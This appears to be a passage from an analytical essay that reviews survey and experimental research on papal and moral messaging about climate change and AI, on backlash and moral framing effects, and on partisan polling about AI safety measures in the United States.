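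Li and colleagues were particularly interested in conservative Catholics, whose church and party now disagreed. These Catholics could change their minds about the climate, think less of the pope in general, or decide that he is a good pope who knows little about this subject. The last option is the easiest, and it is what Bush and Santorum had suggested. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical rated Francis as less credible on climate change than those who had not heard of it, while liberal Catholics who knew of it rated him as more credible.

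These comparisons can't establish that the encyclical polarized people. People with strong opinions about climate change are probably more likely to hear news about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 out of 100 conservatives firmly reject climate science and rate their concern at 2 out of 10, while the other 50 are unsure and rate theirs at 5. If 20 of the firm group and 10 of the unsure group hear about the encyclical, average concern will be 3.0 among those who heard and 3.7 among those who didn't, even if it changed nobody's mind.

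The group that had heard of the encyclical also included people interviewed before its release, who could only have known that Francis was planning one. Their opinions can't have been a response to the text.

Following the same people over time is a better test, and 602 people completed both surveys. Of these, 175 learned of the encyclical between the two interviews. They did not become significantly more polarised about climate change, although the group is too small to rule out a small effect. Ratings of Francis's credibility again tended to follow people's politics. In this smaller group, however, conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to give him low ratings.

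Landrum and colleagues (2017) analysed the same 602 people in more detail, so their study is not independent confirmation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* reports that knowing of the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was or whether they thought it would hurt the poor most. But people who knew of it found the pope more credible on the subject, and the increase was largest among liberals. People who found him more credible were more likely to accept his message.

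Landrum and colleagues describe this as an indirect effect of the encyclical on beliefs. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about climate change have a reason to see a pope who agrees with them as credible. Non-Catholics who knew of the encyclical found Francis more credible on harm to the poor than other non-Catholics did, but knowing of it made no difference among Catholics. Perhaps Catholics already trusted him about as much as they were going to.

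### Experiments with the pope's name

Schuldt and colleagues (2017) ran a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,212 American adults. They briefly exposed a randomly assigned group to Pope Francis before asking about climate change, so differences in who hears the news would not explain the results. Exposure made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. It also made Democrats feel more personally responsible for causing and reducing climate change. The effects were stronger among people who knew more about Francis's position, so the exposure probably worked mainly by reminding them of it.

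This is the best evidence that a pope can strengthen moral concern across party lines. It doesn't show whether a pope can increase support for a law, because none of the three outcomes measured that. Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash (2023), in *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, also note that earlier research had not established whether people were responding to a moral message or to the pope's authority.

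The researchers tested this in Italy, where political parties are less divided over climate change than in the United States. In January 2022 they gave 1,200 people a newspaper-style article about the environmental harm caused by meat, together with a moral message. One group of 400 read that the message came from Pope Francis, another read that it came from a professor of philosophy, and the third saw no name. The researchers then asked whether people would give €20 to an organisation campaigning for a tax on meat.

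Neither name increased willingness to give, and the pope's name made no difference even among Catholics. Highly religious people were more willing to give than others overall, but slightly less willing when the message came from the pope than when no name was attached. Mrchkovska and colleagues call this a slight backlash. But the control group read the same moral message, so the result shows only that adding the pope's name made the message less effective among them.

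A meat tax was also a hard policy to win support for in Italy, because it would raise the price of food that Italians eat often and care about. With 400 people per group, the experiment could have missed a 5-point effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that a pope can persuade people as long as their country is less partisan.

### Why the 2015 studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Schuldt and colleagues asked whether climate change is a moral issue, while Li and colleagues combined questions about its seriousness, its causes and the views of scientists. A conservative who thinks of the pope may be more willing to agree that harming the planet is wrong, but still doubt that people are warming it. Her answers could then contribute to a gain in one study and a widening gap in the other.

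Timing probably mattered too. Li and colleagues held their second round of interviews within weeks of the release, when conservative commentators were attacking the encyclical. Maibach and colleagues went back to people in October, after a papal visit that had brought Francis wide coverage. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) lists earlier Pew Research Center ratings, which suggest that American Catholics' feelings about Francis grew stronger between June and October 2015. The share with a very favourable view of him rose from 52% to 62%, while the share with any favourable view fell from 86% to 81%.

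Most of the evidence that the encyclical divided opinion comes from comparing people who had heard of it with people who had not, which is the weakest of the designs. The randomised experiment deserves more weight, and it found that moral concern rose, including among Republicans. But neither that experiment nor the surveys provide good evidence that Francis won much new support for particular climate policies. Myers and colleagues, who are sympathetic to his message, describe the changes in support for national climate policies as small.

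### What Leo asks about AI

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the treatment of factory workers during industrialisation. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes an 82-page document addressed to governments, technology leaders and society, in which the pope warns that without ethical oversight AI could deepen inequality, weaken human relationships and concentrate power.

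Leo summarized the encyclical himself in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He told his audience that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen the strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. By disarming AI, he meant freeing it from ways of thinking that make it a tool of domination, exclusion and death. He compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and said that any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control.

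His examples included autonomous weapons that people can hardly govern, and algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people health care, jobs or security. He also told his listeners not to fear AI and compared the work ahead to rebuilding Jerusalem's walls under the biblical leader Nehemiah.

"Public control" could easily include independent testing or emergency shutdown requirements, but Leo named neither in the address, so a listener could agree with all of it and still have no opinion on a testing law. If support for such a law didn't rise after the encyclical, it would be hard to tell whether people had rejected Leo's argument or had not connected it with the law. Francis's call to cut carbon dioxide emissions was easier to connect with specific policies.

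Leo was also more modest about his expertise, saying that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace people who do. This makes it harder to dismiss him as a religious leader who has strayed into science, as Santorum dismissed Francis. But if Schonfeld and Winter-Levy are right that Francis persuaded Catholics mainly by changing their view of the facts, a pope who leaves the technical facts to others gives up some of his influence on policy.

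### Leo's popularity and his quarrel with Trump

The Pew Research Center surveyed 9,750 American adults, including 1,848 Catholics, from 26 May to 1 June 2026. Smith reports that 78% of the Catholics had a favourable view of Leo, down from 84% in August 2025. Another 12% had an unfavourable view and 9% had never heard of him. He was most popular among Catholics who attended Mass at least weekly, 85% of whom viewed him favourably, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never went.

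The fall was larger among Republicans. The table includes people who lean towards each party.

| Catholics | Favourable, August 2025 | Favourable, June 2026 | Unfavourable, August 2025 | Unfavourable, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 84% | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| Democrats | 89% | 84% | 2% | 5% |

The gap between the parties in favourable views of Leo grew from 5 points to 12. His encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is unlikely to have reduced his Republican support, even though the interviews began the day after he presented it. A month after *Laudato Si'*, most American Catholics still did not know about Francis's climate campaign, so few are likely to have heard of Leo's encyclical and thought less of him because of it within a week.

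Leo's statements on immigration and war, and President Trump's reply, are a much more obvious cause, and all came between Pew's two surveys. In October 2025, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (2026), Leo expressed concern about the "inhuman" treatment of immigrants in the United States. In April 2026, during the conflict in Iran, he spoke out against war and blamed it on leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence". Trump replied on social media that the pope was weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy.

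Catholics were sharply divided by party over the quarrel. Among Catholic Republicans, 39% thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, compared with 3% of Catholic Democrats, but 32% of them thought Trump had been too critical of Leo. This large dispute took place in the same nine months as the fall in Leo's ratings. Pew's figures can't show how much of the fall it caused, so the fall can't be used to measure the encyclical's effect.

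Catholics' views of Francis also differed by party. Shortly before he died, 88% of Democratic-leaning Catholics and 69% of Republican-leaning ones viewed him favourably, a gap of 19 points, according to Religion News Service. Leo is still somewhat less divisive than Francis was by then.

Smith's report gives no figures on how many people had heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, whether they agreed with it, or what they thought of AI. No established estimate exists of the encyclical's effect on any of these, so claims that it has raised support for AI safety measures, or turned Republicans against them, are guesses.

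A before-and-after study like Maibach and colleagues' would need a panel of people who had answered questions about AI before 25 May 2026. Researchers can run an experiment at any time, however. They could use the Italian design with an added group that reads nothing, and ask about a specific measure such as mandatory independent testing.

### A partisan issue and a partisan messenger

Climate change was already a partisan issue when Francis wrote about it. Among American Catholics, Democrats were 38 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that people were warming the earth. A conservative Catholic who accepted the encyclical would have had to break with most of her political allies, who were telling her that the pope had no expertise on the subject.

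Leo wrote about AI when concern about it was common in both parties. A Republican Catholic can agree with him without giving up a position her party has held for years. The pressure to discount the pope's credibility should therefore be weaker than in 2015, and a gain in moral concern like the one Schuldt and colleagues found among Republicans is more likely to lead to policy support. But if many people already agree with Leo, the gain could be small because few are left to persuade, and the main benefit might be making existing supporters more active.

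In 2015, conservatives seem to have judged Francis's credibility by what they already thought about the climate. With AI, the risk is that Republicans who have turned against Leo over immigration or Iran will judge the issue by what they think of him. Peter Thiel gave them another reason to connect him with the issue in October 2026, when he accused Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity. But 72% of Catholic Republicans still viewed Leo favourably in June, so dislike of him was not yet a reason for most of them to reject what he says about AI.

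## Backlash, polarisation and unwillingness to compromise

Liberals and conservatives were further apart on climate change among Americans who had heard of *Laudato Si'* than among those who had not. That wider gap might be called backlash, a word campaigners and journalists use for at least four outcomes. These outcomes have different causes and call for different responses, so the table separates them, using a message in favour of independent testing of AI as an example.

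| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Recipients move away from the message's position, compared with a control group | Conservatives who read the message support testing less than conservatives who did not |
| Polarisation | The gap between groups widens, even if nobody moves backwards | Support rises by 6 points among liberals and 1 point among conservatives |
| Hardening | People hold their position more firmly, whether or not it has changed | Supporters of testing start to reject any bill that exempts small companies |
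| Objection from the message's own side | People who already agree dislike the way the message argues | Liberals who favour testing refuse to share a message about national loyalty |

If a message causes backlash, the campaigner would have done better to say nothing to that audience. Any of the other three outcomes can be a side effect of a persuasive message, so the campaigner has to judge whether the gain in support outweighs it.

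### Why a message might push people away

One of psychologists' two main explanations for backlash is reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to decide for themselves. A preacher who declares that every decent Christian must support an AI testing law may provoke reactance even in listeners who don't object to testing, and they can restore their sense of freedom by opposing the law.

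Motivated reasoning means interpreting information to reach a conclusion one already prefers. A person who dislikes regulation may accept weak arguments against a testing law and search hard for flaws in the arguments for it. This would normally just make a message supporting the law less effective. Backlash occurs only if she comes up with so many objections that she ends up more opposed than she would have been without the message.

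The two explanations suggest different remedies. Softer wording should reduce reactance, but it will not help much if the listener dislikes the conclusion itself. Moral language seems likely to make both problems worse, since it tells people what they ought to do and implies that those who disagree are in the wrong.

### A climate story that backfired

The best-known climate example is Hart and Nisbet's (2012) *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*. They recruited 240 adults in shopping malls in rural upstate New York and randomly assigned them to three equal groups. Two groups read a news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. The story named eight farmers at risk and showed their photographs. One version said the farmers lived in upstate New York, while the other used the same photographs but said they lived in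 Georgia or France. The control group read nothing.

Neither story changed average support for government action on climate change, because the parties reacted differently. The published coefficients imply that the story about distant farmers raised support by about 1.7 points, on a scale from 3 to 21, among fairly committed Democrats and produced a backlash among Republicans, lowering their support by about the same amount. The effect of the story about local farmers was closer to polarisation without backlash. It raised support by about 1.5 points among Democrats and lowered it by only about 0.4 among Republicans, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

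Hart and Nisbet attribute the result to motivated reasoning. Republicans felt they had less in common with the distant French farmers than with the local ones, while Democrats identified with both equally, and people who identified with the farmers were more supportive of climate policy. But this part of the analysis compares only the two stories, because the control group had no farmers to identify with. Feeling little sympathy for French farmers would explain why a story about them failed to persuade Republicans, but not why Republicans who read it supported climate policy less than those who read no story.

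The sample is also very small for a claim about one party. Each group had 80 people, and the participants leaned Democratic, so perhaps 25 to 30 Republicans read each version. The "strongly partisan" Republicans in the analysis scored only about 4.5 on a scale where 4 means leaning Republican and 6 means strongly Republican.

### Larger tests of backlash

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) looked for backlash in three larger experiments. They first asked people their position on an issue and later randomly assigned them to see evidence or arguments for one side, for the other, or, in most cases, a neutral or mixed comparison.

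The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, within weeks of the mass shooting in Orlando, when the subject was especially heated. The other two experiments recruited people through Mechanical Turk. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives corrected counts of 1,169 participants for the one with videos about the minimum wage and 686 for the one with research reports about the death penalty.

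Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects of information on supporters and opponents of the three policies. Of these, 23 were in the same direction as the information, and 11 were statistically significant. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them and by about 3 points among opponents, though the effect on opponents could be due to chance. Reports that the death penalty deters crime increased belief that it does by similar amounts among its supporters and opponents.

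The count of 23 out of 24 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people contributed to several estimates and most of the effects on gun control were close to zero. But if backlash were common among people who dislike a message's conclusion, at least a few estimates should have been clearly negative.

The death penalty experiment adapted a 1979 study in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students mixed evidence about the death penalty, and supporters and opponents each reported becoming more extreme. That study had no control group and relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Graham and Coppock found such reports to be unreliable. When Guess and Coppock added comparison groups, supporters and opponents no longer moved in opposite directions.

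Guess and Coppock cite some findings of backlash. Nyhan and colleagues (2014) corrected a misperception about vaccines, and people averse to vaccines became less willing to get vaccinated. A follow-up study in 2015 found the same pattern. Zhou (2016) reported that Republicans reacted against climate messages. But Wood and Porter tested 36 factual corrections of political claims and found backfire in only one. Backlash therefore seems possible but unusual. The vaccine result is a reason to test health messages on hesitant people before using them widely.

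### Moving in the same direction by different amounts

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the argument to a larger collection of survey experiments on subjects such as immigration, trade and drone strikes. He finds that people who read an argument or a fact tend to move towards it, usually by about 5 percentage points, whether they are Republicans or Democrats, young or old, supporters or opponents. He argues that researchers who expect backlash often confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it. People can think an argument is poor, resent the person making it, and still shift slightly in its favour.

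One of Coppock's examples also shows how groups can move in the same direction and end up further apart. He and two colleagues asked people to read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. On a 7-point scale, support among Mechanical Turk participants rose by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Republicans were more favourable to begin with, so the article widened the gap by about 0.6 points. Coppock counts this as parallel movement because both effects are positive and he considers the difference minor, but it is also polarisation by the usual definition.

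This is a much better outcome than backlash for someone who wants the flat tax. But a growing gap could later harm AI safety measures if politicians notice it and start treating the issue as belonging to one party.

Coppock makes an exception for messages about which groups support a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. For example, Trump's endorsement of a COVID-19 vaccine reduced vaccination intentions among Americans on average. A religious campaign for AI testing is therefore more likely to cause backlash because of the bishop or politician who delivers it than because of its argument. The same exception would also help explain Hart and Nisbet's result if Republicans inferred from a story about climate victims in France which side had written it, but nobody has tested that.

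Guess and Coppock tested evidence and policy arguments in a fairly neutral setting, and they suggest that backlash may be more likely where opposing sides insult each other. Their average results can also hide people who moved in the opposite direction. A 3-point average gain could mean that 80% of a group moved up by 5 points and 20% moved down by 5.

### How chance can look like backlash

Chance produces many apparent cases of backlash when researchers divide a sample into small groups. Suppose a message about AI testing raises support by 3 points in every group, and a study compares 60 evangelical Republicans who read it with 60 who did not. With support near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/60), or about 9 points, so the estimated effect will be negative about 37% of the time even though the true effect is positive.

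If researchers look at five such groups, the probability that at least one appears to move in the wrong direction is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. Few of these results will be statistically significant. But researchers who test 20 groups still have about a one in five chance of finding at least one significant backlash, and the estimate must be at least 18 points in the wrong direction to be significant. We would therefore expect small studies to report a dramatic backlash in one group if no backlash existed and journals preferred surprising results.

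Guess and Coppock tried to avoid this problem by analysing all the characteristics they had measured in a single statistical model, which estimated an effect for each participant. Whenever an estimate was in the wrong direction, its margin of error included zero. Estimates for individuals are very imprecise, so this doesn't prove that nobody reacted badly, but it provides no evidence that a particular type of person did.

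Hart and Nisbet predicted backlash among Republicans in advance, so they did not find it just by searching through subgroups. But their sample included few Republicans, so their result should count for less than those of the larger experiments. Reinero and colleagues found that appeals to wrongly guessed values backfired among moderates and conservatives. Their sample was much larger, but this finding also needs to be replicated.

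### Moral arguments against surveillance and hiring algorithms

Even a message that persuades everyone who reads it may change how they hold their new opinion. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested this with technologies closely related to AI in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*. All their participants were Americans recruited through the survey website Prolific.

In the first experiment, 2,151 people read a neutral description of technology that police use for crime surveillance and gave their opinions. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to read the same description again or one of three longer versions, each adding an argument against the technology and a factual example. One argument was about harm and misuse, another about intrusion and lost freedom. The third was a nonmoral argument that the technology was expensive and inefficient.

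The second experiment, with 1,590 people, applied the same design to hiring algorithms. It used one moral message, which described the algorithms as harmful and biased, and one nonmoral message about cost and practicality. The third experiment, with 1,015 people, used the same messages but took place in a single session and added questions about compromise.

The researchers measured moral conviction by asking people how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. The table shows each message's effect compared with the neutral description, in standard deviations. If a message raises conviction by 0.2 standard deviations, about 58% of its readers will score above the control group's average, instead of 50%.

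| Experiment and message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1: liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1: nonmoral | −0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 2: harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2: nonmoral | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3: harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3: nonmoral | −0.67 | −0.20 |

The moral and nonmoral messages were about equally effective at persuading people to oppose the technology. In every experiment, moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction, meaning how far they saw their opposition as a moral matter. Nonmoral messages weakened it, although in the first experiment that decrease could have been chance.

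People who read the moral message about hiring algorithms felt more anger and disgust than the control group, and people who read the nonmoral message in the third experiment thought more about cost. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that these reactions explain the changes in conviction, but they did not randomise the emotions and describe this analysis as exploratory.

In the third experiment, the moral and nonmoral messages both made people more certain of their positions and made those positions more extreme. Only the moral message also made the issue more important to them.

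The first experiment also tested moral reframing. The researchers had publicly predicted that people whose opinions rested on concerns about harm or liberty would respond best to the message that matched their concern, but they found no such advantage. With more than 500 people per message, this null result is more informative than most in the field, though the experiment matched messages to people's reasons for a particular opinion rather than to their overall values.

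### What happened to compromise

The third experiment measured compromise in three ways. Participants read about two candidates for mayor who agreed with them about the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that did not support their position, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants then read about two managers who differed in the same way. They said how likely they were to support or work with each candidate and manager.

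Finally, participants played a negotiation game for money. Each chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and was told that the other player held the opposite opinion. The two players reached a deal only if they chose the same policy. The measure of compromise was the share of the payoff that a participant's choice would give the opponent.

The table shows every comparison that Kodapanakkal and colleagues reported, again in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

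| Outcome | Moral message compared with control | Moral message compared with nonmoral | Nonmoral message compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for uncompromising candidate | +0.22* | +0.16* | not reported |
| Support for compromising candidate | not reported | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to work with uncompromising manager | +0.15* | +0.14 | not reported |
| Willingness to work with compromising manager | not reported | −0.25* | +0.04 |
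| Compromise in the game | −0.16* | not reported | −0.06 |

Moral messages made people view politicians who refuse to compromise somewhat more favourably and made people somewhat less willing to compromise themselves. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw the nonmoral message were no more willing to compromise than the control group. Five of the ten comparisons are significant, but three of those are only barely so (p-values between 0.038 and 0.049), so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

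The game is the only measure in which participants had money at stake, and it gives little reason to choose one kind of message over the other. Only the moral message reduced compromise by a statistically significant amount, but Data Colada warns against inferring from this kind of result that two effects differ. The published figures imply a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between the messages, which could easily be due to chance.

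The moral message also hardened people's views more than their behaviour. In this experiment, it raised conviction by 0.55 standard deviations and lowered compromise in the game by only 0.16. Apparently, many people can come to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong and still make a deal.

Evidence from other issues suggests that moral conviction can make compromise harder. Ryan (2017) measured how far people had moralised their attitudes in three studies of economic and non-economic issues, reported in *No Compromise*. People with moralised attitudes were more opposed to compromise, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up material gains. Ryan describes moralisation as a shift from trying to get the most out of a situation to following a rule.

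Ryan measured moral conviction but did not manipulate it, so the people who had it may have differed in other ways. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* reports that holding an extreme position also predicted unwillingness to compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues partly addressed this problem by assigning the moral message at random. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that moral arguments reduce willingness to compromise, and that a single short text does so only slightly.

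Many AI safety measures are themselves compromises. A law requiring independent testing, for example, lets companies keep selling a hiring algorithm that passes. Someone who has come to believe that letting a machine judge job applicants is simply wrong may see that law as permission for an immoral practice and prefer a ban. Kodapanakkal and colleagues asked about opposition to the technology, not about ways of regulating it, so their results can't show whether moral arguments would raise support for testing or turn people against it as a half-measure.

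### Which uses of AI people find unacceptable

Moral frames have less room to moralise an issue that people already see in moral terms. In the studies by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, participants' average moral conviction about technologies such as surveillance and hiring algorithms was between 4.65 and 5 on a 7-point scale before anyone gave them an argument.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans, a sample representative in sex, age and political affiliation, about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from having a romantic relationship with a robot to letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each person rated 12 of these from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable and ticked which of five qualities applied: risk, benefit to someone, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability.

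Average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and the five qualities predicted them very accurately. Thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable item. People also tended to accept shutting down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing, which suggests that people are receptive to arguments about human control. Differences between the uses explained about 37% of the variation in individual ratings, so people broadly agreed on which uses were worse but still differed considerably on each one.

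These results suggest that an argument for independent testing could draw on people's existing concern that AI lets companies and officials avoid responsibility for decisions, but they do not show that the argument would persuade. Participants ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability, which may have strengthened the link between the two. Risk and benefit are also practical considerations, and a person can call a use of AI unacceptable because it works badly, without any moral conviction about it.

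Eriksson and colleagues expected people with more experience of AI to be more accepting of it, and their results fit that. If using AI makes people more comfortable with it, moral objections may weaken as it spreads. But people who are already comfortable with AI may also be more willing to use it.

### Will supporters use the other side's language?

The people who deliver a reframed message may object to its values even if they share its goal. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 liberal Americans who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for more conservative people in their area. They could open it with a message about care for others or with one about loyalty, authority and purity. The messages were otherwise almost identical, and 73% of participants chose the conservative one.

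Liberals who chose the conservative message mostly thought it would work better. Those who refused it were more likely to say they wanted to be true to their own values, and several disliked its patriotic tone. Others refused for tactical reasons, because they thought it sounded pushy and would put conservatives off, which is a worry about reactance. Those who chose it felt less comfortable and sincere about it than they would have felt about the other message, but only by 0.18 points on a 5-point scale.

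Feinberg and Willer had earlier found less enthusiasm for reframing among liberals in a brief follow-up to their 2015 experiments, using messages about same-sex marriage and military spending. Of 171 liberals, 64% thought the reframed text would be more persuasive, and 80% of those said they would use it. That is about half of all the liberals, compared with about 80% of the 105 conservatives.

Liberals were even more reluctant to share a message on their own social media accounts. In *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, Dolan (2026) describes five experiments on this by Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*. In the first two, 378 and 392 people read messages supporting or opposing abortion rights. Some versions emphasised autonomy and harm to individuals, and others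 emphasised family sanctity, social order and spiritual purity. Liberals were significantly less willing to share the message for abortion rights when it emphasised sanctity and order. Conservatives were about equally willing to share either version of the message against abortion rights.

Two larger experiments on immigration, with 1,468 and 922 people, found the same difference between liberals and conservatives. The researchers asked some participants about sharing the message publicly and others about endorsing it privately on an anonymous website. Liberals were slightly more reluctant in public, though the evidence for this is modest. In the last experiment, with 389 people, liberals thought that sharing such messages would spread conservative values, and those who thought so more strongly were less willing to share them.

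These results are compatible with the finding that 73% chose a conservative message for the workshop. That choice was about what would persuade a conservative audience, whereas people who share a post on social media reveal something about themselves to friends and colleagues. The issues may also matter, since liberals are probably more comfortable talking about national pride and clean rivers than about spiritual purity and abortion. All these decisions were hypothetical, however, and people may behave differently with a real workshop or audience.

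The reluctance concerns the wording, and Gamez-Djokic told Dolan that liberals did not necessarily disagree with the cause. In the experiments on Scott Miller, the invented Democratic candidate, his appeals to conservative values did not reduce liberals' support below the control group's. A campaign for AI testing could therefore send a message about loyalty or tradition directly to conservative audiences without losing many liberals, but it should not expect liberal supporters to spread that message.

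Moral messages spread in large part through supporters. In five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people, *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* found that moral and emotional wording increased people's intentions to share a message. A campaigner who replaces supporters' own moral language with their opponents' may lose some of that increase.

### When hardened support is useful

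Kodapanakkal and colleagues acknowledge that a persuader may welcome hardening if they think the new attitude is morally correct. People with moral convictions take part more in politics and collective action. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* makes the same point about groups that fight for policies on moral grounds, and adds that their refusal to compromise can stop legislators from acting.

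Whether hardened support helps a campaign depends on how much the available compromise would achieve and how likely the campaign is to win without it. Suppose legislators would pass a weak AI testing law that achieves 60% as much as the full version, but supporters get nothing if they insist on the full version and lose. Holding out is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning the full law is above 60%. The less a compromise would achieve, the stronger the case for refusing it. A law that lets companies test themselves might achieve so little that uncompromising supporters help the campaign by rejecting it.

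Committed supporters are most valuable after a law has passed. AI companies will have a strong and lasting interest in weakening a testing requirement, while most people it protects will never notice that it helped them. Voters who see testing as a matter of right and wrong are more likely to keep defending it than voters who once agreed that it was cost-effective. They may also be harder to persuade if companies later claim that testing has become too expensive.

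The same moral argument can also harden opponents. The question about moral conviction does not distinguish between people who think a technology is wrong and people who think it is right, so some of the increase that Kodapanakkal and colleagues found may have come from participants who still supported the technology. An opponent of AI testing who hears that testing is a moral duty may start to see economic freedom as a moral duty too. If neither side will compromise, a legislature is unlikely to pass anything.

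It is also unclear how long hardening lasts. Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured conviction right after people read a message. In Coppock's experiments, only about a third to a half of the change in opinion remained after ten days. If moral conviction fades as quickly, a single article or sermon won't create lifelong defenders of a testing law or do much to obstruct a deal in the legislature a month later. Years of repeated moral argument could do both, but no experiment has followed people for that long.

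## Where religious and political groups already stand on AI

Few Americans oppose AI safety measures, so a message in favor of them has few people left to win over. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86% of adults support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

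### The ceiling on support

When 86% of people already support a policy, as with independent standards, framing can add at most 14 points, and a realistic frame will add far less. If a frame persuaded one in ten of the rest, support would rise by 1.4 points. An experiment would need about 9,600 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, so a study of ordinary size would probably miss it.

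Support is lower for stricter measures. Quinnipiac also offered people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Framing therefore has much more room to raise support for a halt than for standards. People can also feel more strongly about a measure they already favour. Of the 73% who were concerned about human survival, about half were only "somewhat" concerned, and an experiment with a yes-or-no question would not detect whether they became more concerned.

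Ceiling effects can also make a frame seem better suited to one party than it is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center conducted from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. If a message persuaded one in ten of the unconvinced in each party, agreement would rise by 4.6 points among Republicans and 2.4 among Democrats, because more Republicans were unconvinced at the start. A researcher who had written the message around conservative values might credit those values with the difference. To avoid this mistake, the experiment would need a standard message as well as a control group.

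### Where the parties agree and differ

The table compares the parties on four questions. The first comes from a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), the second from a May 2026 Fox News poll, the third from the AP-NORC poll, and the fourth from a February and March survey of employed people by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
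|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Regulation should put protecting the public ahead of innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | not reported | 54% |
| Worried about losing work to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 50% | 41% | 32% |

Republicans and Democrats consider AI about equally dangerous, and large majorities of both want the public protected from it. They differ more on how fast AI is developing and whether it threatens their own jobs. Most people in both parties also want the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about environmental harm.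 Republicans may therefore put up little resistance to arguments for independent testing until an opponent says that testing would let China catch up. President Trump already makes that argument against a slowdown.

Overall concern about AI has barely changed since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in summer 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, but by June 2025 the parties were almost level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to a Pew analysis reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In December 2025, Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried had risen by 7 points in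 two years, and by 10 points among Democrats. These polls asked different questions, so the 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll doesn't measure how far the parties have moved apart. Still, Democrats seem to have become more worried relative to Republicans, and if that continues, opinion on AI could come to split by party, as opinion on climate change does.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped to handle the issue. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. A party leader who endorsed an AI testing law would therefore have less trust to draw on than they might on a more established issue.

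### Why salience may be scarcer than support

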